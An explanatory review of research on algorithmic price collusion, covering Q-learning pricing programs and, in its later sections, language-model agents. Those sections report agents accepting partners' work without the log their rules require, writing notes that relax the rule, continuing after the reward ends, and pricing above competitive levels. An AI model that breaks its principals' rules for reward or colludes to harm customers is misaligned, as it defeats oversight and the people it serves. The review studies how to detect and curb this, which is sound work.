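A small amount of economic knowledge mostly solved this problem. When Asker and colleagues built in the assumption that a higher price never increases sales, final prices ranged from 2.03 to 3.84. Random experimentation helped less, and the median price was still 4.15 at the highest rate they tried.

Banchio and Mantegazza describe a related mechanism, spontaneous coupling, in which programs that do experiment at random make the same mistakes at the same time. It can arise in the two-price game, for example, between two programs that consider only current profit and, after each result, move an estimate 5% of the way toward the profit just earned.

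1. Both programs charge the high price, and their estimates for it are close to 10.
2. Occasional experiments with the low price earn 12. One program switches to it, and the other soon follows.
3. Both now earn 6, so their estimates for the low price fall. An estimate that had reached 12 drops below 10 after eight periods.
4. The estimates for the high price are still close to 10, because the programs have hardly used it since. Both switch back at about the same time and earn 10 again.

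A program that tried the high price alone in the third step would earn only 3 and begin to correct its estimate, but programs that seldom experiment will rarely do this. Although the programs experiment independently, their errors are correlated because each program's profit depends on both prices. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this coupling can sustain high prices without reward or punishment in the kind of market Asker and colleagues studied. Coupled bidding programs can also divide advertising keywords among themselves.

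In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated battery operators and similarly suggested that the programs' seemingly collusive decisions could result from imperfect exploration rather than excessive sophistication. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the seemingly collusive ones, as one would expect if the high prices were a mistake.

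These studies show that high prices are possible without punishment. The programs of Calvano and colleagues may have reached high prices in a different way, because they stored past prices, took future profit into account and experimented at random for a long time.

### Changing how the programs explore

In their 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues returned to the market with identical goods and compared two ways of exploring. Some programs started with estimates that were far too high, as in Asker and colleagues' main simulations, while others started with neutral estimates and experimented at random. The cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2. When the programs had no memory, those that experimented at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those that started with high estimates settled much higher.

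They then gave the programs a memory of the last period's prices and varied the discount factor.

| | Future profit counts for almost nothing | Future profit counts heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates start too high | High prices | High prices |
| Neutral estimates, random experiments | Competitive prices | High prices |

Poor exploration and punishment of price cuts can each produce high prices without the other. Where the programs explored badly, making them impatient did not bring prices down, so punishment cannot explain those prices. Where they explored well, prices were high only if the programs were patient enough for punishment to matter. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the high prices of patient, well-trained programs can be genuinely collusive. In their forced-undercut tests, only these programs punished a price cut, which supports that conclusion.

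This is the best evidence for genuine collusion, and simple forms of the exploration argument cannot explain it. Asker and colleagues had found random experiments less effective, but their algorithms started with estimates that were too high and stopped experimenting after 10,000 periods. In the 2023 simulations, prices also moved closer to cost as random experiments played a larger part.

However, besides making threats stronger, patience gives programs an additional way to make mistakes. An impatient program's estimate for a price cut reflects only the immediate profit, while a patient program's estimate also includes the value of the situation the price cut leads to. If the program has rarely been in that situation, it may undervalue it and so reject a profitable price cut. Comparing discount factors therefore does not show whether patient programs reject price cuts because of such mistakes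 or because they correctly estimate the losses from punishment.

### Testing the response for signs of punishment

In their 2026 audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze the policies of their 1,024 trained pairs, repeated the forced undercut, and got the same result. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average. In 98% of pairs, prices returned to their earlier pattern, after an average of 4.7 periods. They then looked for evidence that this response was a punishment.

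#### Raising the price instead

When one program was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, from about 1.78 to about 1.51. Prices then recovered as they had after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already found this pattern in the same market.

Responding to a rival's price rise is compatible with genuine collusion. Under grim trigger, for example, a seller can respond to any departure from the agreed price, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept. Calvano and colleagues still call the response puzzling in their 2023 note, because a rival's higher price does the other seller no harm. The drop and recovery in prices therefore cannot show that a program recognises undercutting as a threat.

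#### Facing a real punisher

Next, each trained program played against a hand-written grim-trigger policy. The policy started at a cooperative price and would switch permanently to the Nash price if undercut. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 programs (77%) had undercut it, and they never returned to cooperation.

The programs clearly have not learned a general rule against provoking punishers. The test is weaker evidence about how they behave with their own partners. A frozen program has learned mostly from situations its own partner created, so an unfamiliar opponent may put it in situations it has little training for. The program could still have learned to avoid provoking the partner it trained with.

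The programs' tables were large enough to hold a punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules into tables of the same size, and both worked as intended. One charged the Nash price only while its rival undercut. The other punished forever, using its own last price as a record that punishment had begun. The learned tables had no comparable structure, and their entries looked almost random away from a pair's usual prices.

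#### Returning from anywhere

When two policies are frozen, the last two prices determine the next two. There are only 225 possible pairs of prices, so the sellers must eventually settle on constant prices or repeat a cycle. Such an end point is called an attractor. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of policies (89%), play reached the same attractor from every starting point, so prices would have returned to it after any disturbance.

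Prices can return to their earlier level without any learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested pairs of policies made from random tables, which returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs. The random pairs took about 14 periods to return, while trained pairs took about 5. Training also makes prices more likely to return to a high level.

Calvano and colleagues had already reported in 2020 that 92% of their sessions returned to the long-run prices from every starting point. They took this as a sign that the programs had learned to resume cooperation after a punishment. The finding is therefore undisputed and fits both explanations.

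In the two-price game, sellers can punish undercutting even when their policies have a single attractor. Suppose each seller charges the high price if both charged the same price in the last period, and the low price otherwise. After an undercut, both charge the low price once and then return to the high price. They also reach the high price from every other situation, so it is the only attractor. An undercutter earns 12 and then 6 before cooperation resumes, instead of 10 in each period. With a discount factor above 1/2, neither seller can gain from any deviation, so this is genuine collusion.

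That example also weakens the argument from small price cuts. Nothing built into a table of prices makes them move smoothly, so prices can fall further before they recover whether or not the fall is a punishment. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, den Boer and colleagues showed that policies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same response to an undercut. They concluded that a proper test would check every possible deviation.

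### A failed undercut and a profitable plan

Den Boer and colleagues could check every deviation by brute force only in a market with two prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a way to check them all with 15 prices. If the partner's policy is fixed, finding the best response is a single-agent problem with 225 situations. Dynamic programming solves it exactly by calculating the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it.

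A one-period undercut lost money in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%), which supports the 2020 finding. But the best plan for deviating earned, on average, 17.5% more than the learned policy. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were playing a best response.

A variation on the two-price game shows that the two results are compatible. Suppose B charges high unless A undercuts it. After being undercut, B charges low for one period and then charges high again, whatever A did in that period. If the discount factor is 0.4, A's options include the following.

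| A's plan | A's earnings | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Always charge high | 10, 10, 10, 10, … | 16.7 |
| Undercut once, then return to high | 12, 3, 10, 10, … | 15.9 |
| Always charge low | 12, 6, 12, 6, … | 17.1 |

B's response makes a single undercut unprofitable, but A can still gain by always charging a low price. An analyst who forced A to undercut once and then returned it to charging a high price would wrongly conclude that B's punishment was sufficient.

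The same distinction may explain a large disagreement about equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues reported that both programs played a best response along their usual path in about half of the sessions in their 2020 paper. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in only one of 1,024 pairs. They believe the earlier check considered only deviations that change a single price and then return to the learned policy, so it would miss a profitable plan that keeps deviating.

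A real competitor might not easily earn the 17.5% gain, because to calculate the plan it would have to know its rival's entire policy, and the rival would have to keep following it. Part of the gain also depends on training. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs to the original stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4%, and a single undercut was still unprofitable in all five. These pairs show that the original rule does not remove the problem, but they are too few to estimate the gain precisely.

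Part of the remaining disagreement is about which deviations a punishment has to deter. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence incomplete because it works against a single undercut but not against the best plan for deviating. They argue that high prices survive because the programs never try the profitable deviations.

The rival's response could still help keep prices high because of how Q-learning works. A program estimates the value of an undercut as the immediate profit plus the value of continuing with the prices it currently rates best. This is roughly the value of the single undercut in the test, which really is unprofitable because of the rival's response. This explanation would fit the finding that programs that heavily discount future profits price competitively. The program would miss the better plan because it has too little experience with the later steps. The audit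 cannot confirm this interpretation because it used only one discount factor.

### New partners

In the rematching test from the first section, which covered 2,000 matchings with learning off, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. If a program had learned a punishment strategy of its own, that strategy might be expected to work against other programs trained in the same way. The index fell almost as far, to 0.138, when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so the drop did not happen simply because the programs were used to different price levels.

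If both sellers charged the average price, an index of 0.669 would correspond to a profit gain of about 87%, and an index of 0.134 to a gain of about 22%. That drop would closely match the initial fall from 85% to about 20% in the rematching by Calvano and colleagues.

Eschenbaum and colleagues had also paired programs with new partners and turned learning off, in a version of the market with 20 possible prices. Prices fell to the Nash level on average, according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. Eschenbaum and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting, meaning each program had adapted too closely to its training partner. Lanctot and colleagues had described the same weakness in other multi-agent systems and called it joint policy correlation.

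When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each program see only its own last price, high prices did persist after the programs were rematched. A program that cannot see its rival's price cannot respond to an undercut, so these prices could not have depended on the threat of punishment. High prices that persist after rematching are therefore not enough to show that collusion is genuine. A drop in prices after rematching does not rule out genuine collusion either, because two programs could have learned a punishment scheme that works only between them.

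When rematched programs kept learning in the 2020 study, they settled on high prices again in less than a tenth of the original training time, but with somewhat lower profits. Profits returned to their original level when the programs were allowed to experiment again. How much this matters in practice depends on how often prices change. If relearning takes 30,000 periods, it lasts about three weeks if prices change every minute and more than three years if they change every hour.

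Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which is impossible with human managers. The rematching results suggest that such a test should include unfamiliar rivals as well as the usual one. A program tested only with its usual rival might appear to have a collusive strategy when the high prices depend on that particular pair.

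### Policies, learning and rules

The frozen policies explain how a trained pair keeps its prices high, but only when considered together. The same policy produces high prices with its training partner and much lower ones with most others. It would therefore be misleading to attribute the outcome to one program's strategy, even though each program would keep charging high prices with its original partner after learning had stopped.

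The learning process is responsible for much more. In Asker and colleagues' market, prices fell from about 8.4 to 2.13 when programs updated every estimate instead of one, with the same rules and payoffs. Programs that remembered past prices and valued future profit could still settle above the competitive level when they updated every estimate, though well below where they settled when they updated only one. Since the firm deploying a program chooses how the program learns, this part of the explanation also involves the firm.

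The market's rules make high prices possible and affect how high they are. Repeated play with visible prices allows punishment in equilibrium, but by the folk theorem it also allows many other outcomes. In the 2020 simulations, the profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. It fell below 60% when an additional seller entered and left at random. Part of the drop with more sellers is probably due to learning, because each added seller makes the algorithms' tables much larger and leaves fewer trials per entry. When Calvano and colleagues increased the amount of experimentation with three sellers, the gain rose to almost 75%.

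The effect of a rule, such as how many prices sellers can choose from, is difficult to separate from the effect of learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices from 15 to 100, and the collusion index fell from 0.64 to 0.24. Calvano and colleagues made the same change and still found a profit gain of 70%. The choice of measure explains only part of this difference, since an index of 0.24 would correspond to a profit gain of about 37% if both sellers charged the average price. The length of training probably explains the rest. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million periods whatever the number of prices, whereas Calvano and colleagues continued until the policies were stable. An analyst who tested the rule with only one of these training schedules could greatly overestimate or underestimate its effect.

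## When language-model agents collude, is it the model or the incentive?

Language-model agents allow experiments that are hard to run on Q-learning programs. A language model is usually trained before the game starts and adapts by rereading a record of the game so far. An experimenter can copy, edit or delete that record, and can replace the model without changing the rules. The most informative experiments of this kind use a game in which two agents check each other's work.

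### A rule that nobody can follow

Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced the game in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Two copies of a model play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent completes its own task, such as deciding whether a short Python function meets its specification. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's answer. An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log, the record of every tool the partner used. A message holds at most 200 characters, so five rounds carry about 1,000, while a typical log has 3,000 to 17,000. The log never fits, so an agent that follows this rule has to reject every time.

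The scoring favours breaking the rule. An agent earns 10 points if it correctly judges its partner's answer, and another 10 if its partner correctly judges the agent's answer. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculated the points an agent that has seen no log can expect from its verdict. If the partner's answer is correct with probability p, accepting earns 10p on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). The model they studied solved about 87% of its tasks, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting about 1.3.

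Within an episode, accepting earns more whatever the partner does, so it is a dominant choice, like the low price in the two-price game. "Collusion" in these studies means only that both agents accept without the log. Unlike members of a price cartel, who each gain by undercutting the rest, the agents don't need to trust or threaten each other. However, their instructions ask them to maximise their reward while complying with the rule. Equilibrium analysis shows that the points reward collusion, but it doesn't show whether a given model will put the points above the rule.

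Most models eventually colluded. According to *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. This measure is generous, because a run counts even if both agents accept in only one of its ten episodes. Luo and colleagues rescored the released runs on ten of the 50 task sequences and instead reported the share of episodes in which both agents accepted. The table shows five of the ten models, and its third column applies the formula above to each model's success rate.

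| Model | Tasks solved | Expected gain from accepting instead of rejecting | Collusive episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.0% | 7.2 points | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.0% | 6.8 points | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.0% | 6.4 points | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.5% | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5% | 6.7 points | 85% |

Gemma had slightly more to gain from accepting than Gemini 3.7 Flash did, yet it colluded about a sixth as often. The size of the incentive therefore cannot explain the differences between models, although ten runs per model are too few to rank them precisely.

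Agents usually begin by following the rule. Each time they reject correct work, they receive feedback that their verdict was wrong and write a private note about what to learn from the episode. Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 agents running Qwen3.6 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that were still rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 63.8% of the time after such a note, and 11.4% after other notes. This doesn't prove that the notes caused the change, since the same feedback could have produced both the note and the acceptance.

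### Saving a history and changing one thing

Cahyono asked whether collusion, once formed, still depends on the reward. The experiment used three models, code-checking tasks and two rounds of messages per episode. Each pair played with the reward until both agents had accepted without the log in two episodes. Cahyono saved the full record at that point, collected 15 of these histories for each model, then resumed each one several times with a different change each time.

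Pairs differ in how quickly and firmly they begin to collude, so comparing separate groups of pairs would mix those differences with the effect of the change. This save-and-branch design avoids that problem by using each history as its own control. The models' weights stay fixed, but the agents keep adding to their memory after the change, so this is a short re-learning test of three to five episodes.

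The table gives the share of episodes after the change in which both agents accepted without the log.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and a notice announces it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
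| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Collusion never started without the reward. Once it had started, stopping the reward made little difference to two of the models, even when every later episode opened with a notice that the reward was no longer given. One DeepSeek agent reasoned, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept," although the protocol required it to reject. The instructions still told the agents to maximise their reward, which might have sustained the collusion, so Cahyono also deleted that instruction for GPT-6-Luna. The collusion rate was 59% without the instruction and 56% with it.

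Wiping the agents' memory had a much larger effect, but it ended collusion completely only when the reward had stopped too. DeepSeek agents colluded in 79% of episodes with only the reward, 100% with only the memory, 100% with both, and 0% with neither. Someone who removed only the reward would conclude that it was irrelevant. The interaction effect is negative (100 − 100 − 79 + 0 = −79), as it is when either of two causes is enough. But the causes are not independent, because the reward had produced the behaviour that the memory recorded. The reward is therefore needed to explain why the agents began to collude, even though their memory explains why they continued after the reward stopped.

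A small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories supports this explanation. After the reward stopped without notice, the agents could remember only their last five episodes. Collusion declined as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and no agent accepted from the fifth episode onward. Pairs that kept their full memory still colluded in 72% of episodes six to ten.

The models also relied on different parts of the record. Deleting past messages ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna and reduced it to 45% for Gemini, but left it at 100% for DeepSeek. Deleting the private notes left collusion at 66%, 100% and 90%, in the order of the table. The notes may still help collusion start, but the agents mostly did not need them to continue colluding.

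### Replacing one of the colluders

When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one agent with a fresh copy, the pair never colluded again, but only because the new agent always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts when the agents were GPT-6-Luna, 99% when they were DeepSeek and 56% when they were Gemini.

With the reward still in place, the newcomers also began to accept. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded too quickly for a difference to show. Collusion also formed again in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. Q-learning programs tend to lose their high prices when rematched, but Cahyono suggests that the language models had learned that a summary is enough evidence,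 a lesson that doesn't depend on who the partner is.

The agents showed little sign of protecting each other. In an exploratory test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received the complete log, and a truthful "no" took 10 points from its partner. The colluding agents had accepted in 50 of 60 verdicts, but they answered the auditor truthfully all 60 times.

### Penalties, audits and a repaired channel

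Ignoring any effect on the partner's later verdicts, a 10-point penalty for accepting without the log should make rejecting the best response. Accepting now earns 10p − 10, which is at most zero, while rejecting earns 10(1 − p), which is at least zero. Yet an unexplained penalty had no clear effect on any of the models. The agents saw only a lower reward, and four episodes may have been too few for them to infer the reason.

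When a message named the violation, GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate fell to 19%, from 83% over the same four episodes without a penalty. The other two models still colluded in more than 80% of episodes. The penalty was the same size with and without the message, so GPT-6-Luna's additional drop came from the information in the message, not from a change in the points.

Cahyono also removed the original obstacle and notified the agents that complete logs could now get through. Cahyono made one agent's work faulty for three episodes. Its partner accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases each for GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek, and in 2 of 45 for Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it. Cahyono concludes that removing the cause of collusion ends it immediately.

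That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. This test measures how often one agent accepts bad work that it can inspect, while the table measures how often two agents accept work that they cannot inspect. The quality of the work also changed at the same time as the repair. Colluding agents clearly could still use a log when they had one, but the test doesn't show whether they would go back to accepting summaries if the 200-character limit were restored.

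The save-and-branch design has limits too. It includes only pairs that colluded within ten episodes, and slower pairs might stop more easily. Two models had rates so close to 100% that a partial effect would not have been visible. The effect of announcing the end of the reward also depends on the task. In a small test where GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, the announcement cut collusion to 1 of 25 episodes, compared with 56% after the same announcement on the code tasks.

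### Training the agents to keep the rule

Luo and colleagues retrained the model and left the rule, the message limit, the points and the feedback unchanged. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, with a separate training reward that the agents never saw during play.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, verdict correct | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log arrived, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
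| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, this reward takes no account of whether the partner's answer was correct. A more obvious reward would favor correct verdicts and add a penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict of either kind earns +1, a wrong rejection earns −1, and a wrong acceptance earns −(1 + λ), where λ is the extra penalty. If the partner is right with probability p, then without the log accepting is worth p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average and rejecting is worth 1 − 2p. Accepting remains the better choice unless λ is at least (4p − 2)/(1 − p). With agents that are right 87% of the time, λ must be about 11. At 99% it must be 196, because an unchecked acceptance is less likely to be wrong when the partner is more capable.

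After 192 training runs of six episodes each, Luo and colleagues tested the model in full ten-episode runs on ten task sequences held out of training. Collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. In a version of the game where logs could get through, the model accepted 92.3% of the time after receiving a complete log, almost exactly as often as before, so it had not simply learned to reject everything.

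The trained agents rejected more work, so they were told more than three times as often as the untrained agents that they had wrongly rejected correct work. They were less likely to respond by writing a note that relaxed the rule, and when they did, they acted on it in the next episode only 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training. The change also held when a trained agent was paired with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 69% for its partner.

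The reasoning that identifies the model as the cause would also identify the reward as the cause, because Cahyono's pairs that never had a reward did not collude either. The two results are compatible if collusion requires both a reward that favours accepting and a model that lets the reward outweigh the rule. Luo and colleagues trace the behaviour to the feedback, but then stop it without changing the feedback.

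The published figures also don't show whether training works better than repairing the channel. The 1.0% is the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log, while Cahyono's 0 to 2 cases in 45 are acceptances of deliberately faulty work. Luo and colleagues report that their trained agents rejected 70.4% of incorrect work, up from 25.0%, but those errors arose naturally, and the figure includes episodes in which no log could get through. They trained and tested the model in a single game, so it's unclear whether it would follow a different rule as reliably.

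### Four models in the same market

The replacement test is harder to use in markets because fresh agents may not behave competitively. Cahyono tried to repeat it with GPT-6-Luna in a market with two sellers, but the fresh agents opened above the monopoly price. Replacing a colluder therefore raised prices, and that rise is weak evidence about whether collusion had survived.

Researchers have instead compared different models and different instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that the agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and that seemingly innocuous changes to the prompt affected how much more. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that prices stayed above the competitive level across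 the prompts tested. Wording therefore seems to affect how far prices rise above that level, but not to be the only cause of the rise.

Lee kept the prompt fixed and changed the models. Four sellers used the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to a minimum. Lee prompted each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without mentioning coordination or undercutting. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods and measured profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level.

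When all four sellers used the same model, average profit was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The rules, payoffs and instructions were the same in every case, so the choice of model made a large difference. GPT's figure was negative because its sellers priced too high, not because they competed. Their average price was 2.62, so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying.

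Lee concludes that collusion is a property of the model, but the mixed markets suggest that this is only part of the explanation. DeepSeek sellers scored 0.24 among themselves, 0.39 in a market shared with two Claude sellers, and 0.87 with two Gemini sellers. Gemini always opened at 3.00, above the other models' average opening prices, and markets with Gemini and either Claude or DeepSeek tended to settle at high prices. In the market Gemini shared with DeepSeek, however, DeepSeek made the larger profit because it charged slightly less, averaging 1.79 to Gemini's 1.85.

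Markets with one of each model had a profit score of 0.02, compared with an average of 0.40 for the four single-model markets. But the market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had the highest profits of any market, at 0.92, so it is too early to conclude that mixing models protects customers. None of the seven differences between mixed markets and their single-model counterparts remained significant in Lee's main test after a correction for multiple comparisons.

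The high prices may also have little to do with punishment. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their own prices in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. A seller who drops to 1.50 while three rivals stay at the monopoly price earns 0.34 per period instead of 0.20, so undercutting would often have raised a seller's profit. Unlike Calvano and colleagues, Lee did not force any seller to undercut, but the weak responses look more like spurious collusion than genuine collusion.

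The models may also keep prices high because their prompts tell them to maximise profit, but some of the results don't fit this explanation. In 4 of the 20 Gemini-only markets, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

### One model with different instructions

Keppo and colleagues kept the model fixed in most of their experiments and changed its instructions or its rivals. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in a market with two sellers, a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. When they told both agents to value future profit highly, prices settled 22% above the competitive level. When they told both to ignore the future, prices settled at the competitive level. Prices were 10% above that level when they gave each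 agent a different one of these instructions, and 7% above it when both agents valued future profit highly but only one could see its rival's past prices.

The same model can therefore produce high or competitive prices depending on a number in its prompt. This fits the role of patience in repeated games, but it doesn't show that the agents reasoned strategically, and a second model's results give reason to doubt that they did. Two patient agents running GPT-5-mini charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price. If both charged that price, each would earn about 0.24 per period, barely more than the 0.22 they would earn at the competitive price. Two impatient agents charged 1.05, just above their cost of 1. A seller facing a rival at that price could more than triple its immediate profit by charging about 1.33. GPT-5-mini responded strongly to the instruction, but it didn't choose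 the most profitable price in either case.

Some of the other comparisons have more than one possible explanation. Prices were only 2% to 8% above the competitive level when a language model faced a Q-learning program. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning program could not interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. However, the program had trained against another Q-learning program and had only the experiment's 1,000 periods to adapt, so the change of partner alone might explain the low prices.

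Adding sellers weakens collusion less than the reported figures suggest, because part of the fall in prices is the ordinary effect of more competition. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, but they compare all of these with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers enter. For four sellers and the same demand formula, Lee calculated a competitive price of 1.33, so the average price of 1.63 is about 23% above it, almost the same markup as with two sellers. With five sellers the competitive price is about 1.31, and the reported price of 1.51 is about 15% above it.

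Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version hardly changed the final price, which was 21% above the competitive level. The agents took more than twice as long to reach it.

### Written prohibitions and enforced rules

If a prompt can encourage high prices, another might prevent them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written prohibition on collusion with an enforced one. In its market, two firms each choose how much of two goods to produce, and each firm can make one of the goods more cheaply. The firms can collude by specialising, each leaving one good to the other. Some specialisation also happens under competition, so the researchers measured how far it exceeded the competitive level and graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

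Each of the three conditions had 90 runs, with three models in both same-model and mixed pairs. When nothing discouraged collusion, the average grade was 3.1, and collusion was severe in half of the runs. Adding a written ban on collusion to the prompts did not reliably reduce it. In the third condition, a monitor checked the public records for signs of market division, and repeated violations led to warnings, fines and suspension. The average grade fell to 1.8, and collusion was severe in 5.6% of runs.

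Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute this to incentives. Enforcement deters a firm that cares only about profit if the probability of a penalty, multiplied by its cost, is at least the extra profit from collusion. For example, if dividing the market adds 50 to a firm's profit and the monitor catches one violation in four, the penalty has to cost at least 200. But besides changing the payoffs, the enforced condition gave each firm a notice every round about its status, the possible penalties and how to return to good standing. In Cahyono's experiment, a message of this kind had a much larger effect on GPT-6-Luna than the penalty alone, so the fines may not explain the whole effect here either.

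The improvement may also overstate the benefit to customers. The monitor and the grades both rely on signs of market division, so a firm could avoid fines and improve its grade by spreading its production more evenly, without producing more in total or lowering prices. A penalty tied to prices would avoid this problem. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) simulates a regulator whose penalties are concentrated in periods of sustained high prices and fade as prices return to the competitive level.

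Written prohibitions sometimes work. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. They ran each condition only five times, but the drop is too large to be plausibly due to chance. GPT-5-mini was also one of the three models that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used, so the choice of model cannot fully account for the different results. The prohibitions were worded differently, and an agent may recognise a high price as collusion more easily than a decision to specialise in the good it makes more cheaply. The prohibition may also have helped in some of the six pairings without this showing in the average.

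## How do the incentives of the people who deploy agents enter?

In the experiments on language-model sellers, researchers chose the models and wrote the prompts. In a real market, firms make these choices with their own profit in mind. There are then two games. In the first, every deployer chooses an algorithm, an objective and settings. In the second, the agents play one another, usually many times. The results of the second game are the deployers' payoffs in the first, so a deployer will prefer whichever agent earns the most against the agents that others are likely to choose, even if that agent looks incompetent to someone who sees only the second game.

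### Misreporting to one's own agent

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) calls the game between the users who deploy agents a meta-game. The agents use regret-minimising algorithms. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single action in every round, and these algorithms push average regret per round towards zero. Each user gives their agent a private number, such as a production cost, and the agent optimises for whatever number it receives. It seems obvious that users should report the truth.

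One of their examples shows why they might not. Two firms choose how much to produce. If they produce q₁ and q₂ units, the market price is 60 − q₁ − q₂, and each unit costs 30 to make. (Kolumbus and Nisan use the same market in smaller units.) If the firms report costs of x₁ and x₂, firm 1's agent learns to produce, on average,

q₁ = (60 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3

and firm 2's agent follows the same formula with the costs swapped. When both firms report 30, each agent produces 10 units, the price is 40 and each firm earns 100. If firm A reports 24 instead, its agent produces 14 units and B's agent cuts back to 8. The price falls to 38, but A now earns 8 on each of 14 units, or 112.

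| | B reports 30 | B reports 24 |
|---|---|---|
| A reports 30 | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 64, B earns 112 |
| A reports 24 | A earns 112, B earns 64 | A earns 72, B earns 72 |

Reporting 24 is the better choice whatever the other firm does, and it remains an equilibrium when the firms may report any cost. Both firms end up worse off than if they had reported their true costs, while customers pay 36 instead of 40. The agents could not have found this strategy themselves, because a regret-minimising agent takes its rival's production as given, whereas the firm knows that the rival's agent will respond by producing less.

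An analyst who examined only the agents would probably misread the result. Each agent produces 12 units. At the true cost of 30, a firm whose rival produces 12 would do best to produce 9, earning 81 instead of 72. The best-response gain is therefore 9, which looks like poor learning. At the reported cost of 24, the gain is zero, so the agents learned their task perfectly. They overproduce because their deployers understated the cost to them.

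Misreporting can also help both users. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, a user with a dominant strategy earns 2 when both users are truthful. When both misreport, that user's earnings approach 3 and the other user also gains.

### Why the auction's payment rule matters

People who bid for themselves in a second-price auction can do no better than bidding what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan found in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) that this no longer holds when people hand the bidding to learning agents.

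Suppose an item is worth 0.4 to one user and 0.5 to a rival. If both tell their agents the truth, the first user's agent almost always loses. If the first user claims a value of 1 instead, the agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 every time. The rival's agent then loses every auction, so every bid earns it zero and it never learns to raise its bids to 0.5. Its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5, and the average price is only about 0.27. The first user wins every time and earns about 0.13 per auction.

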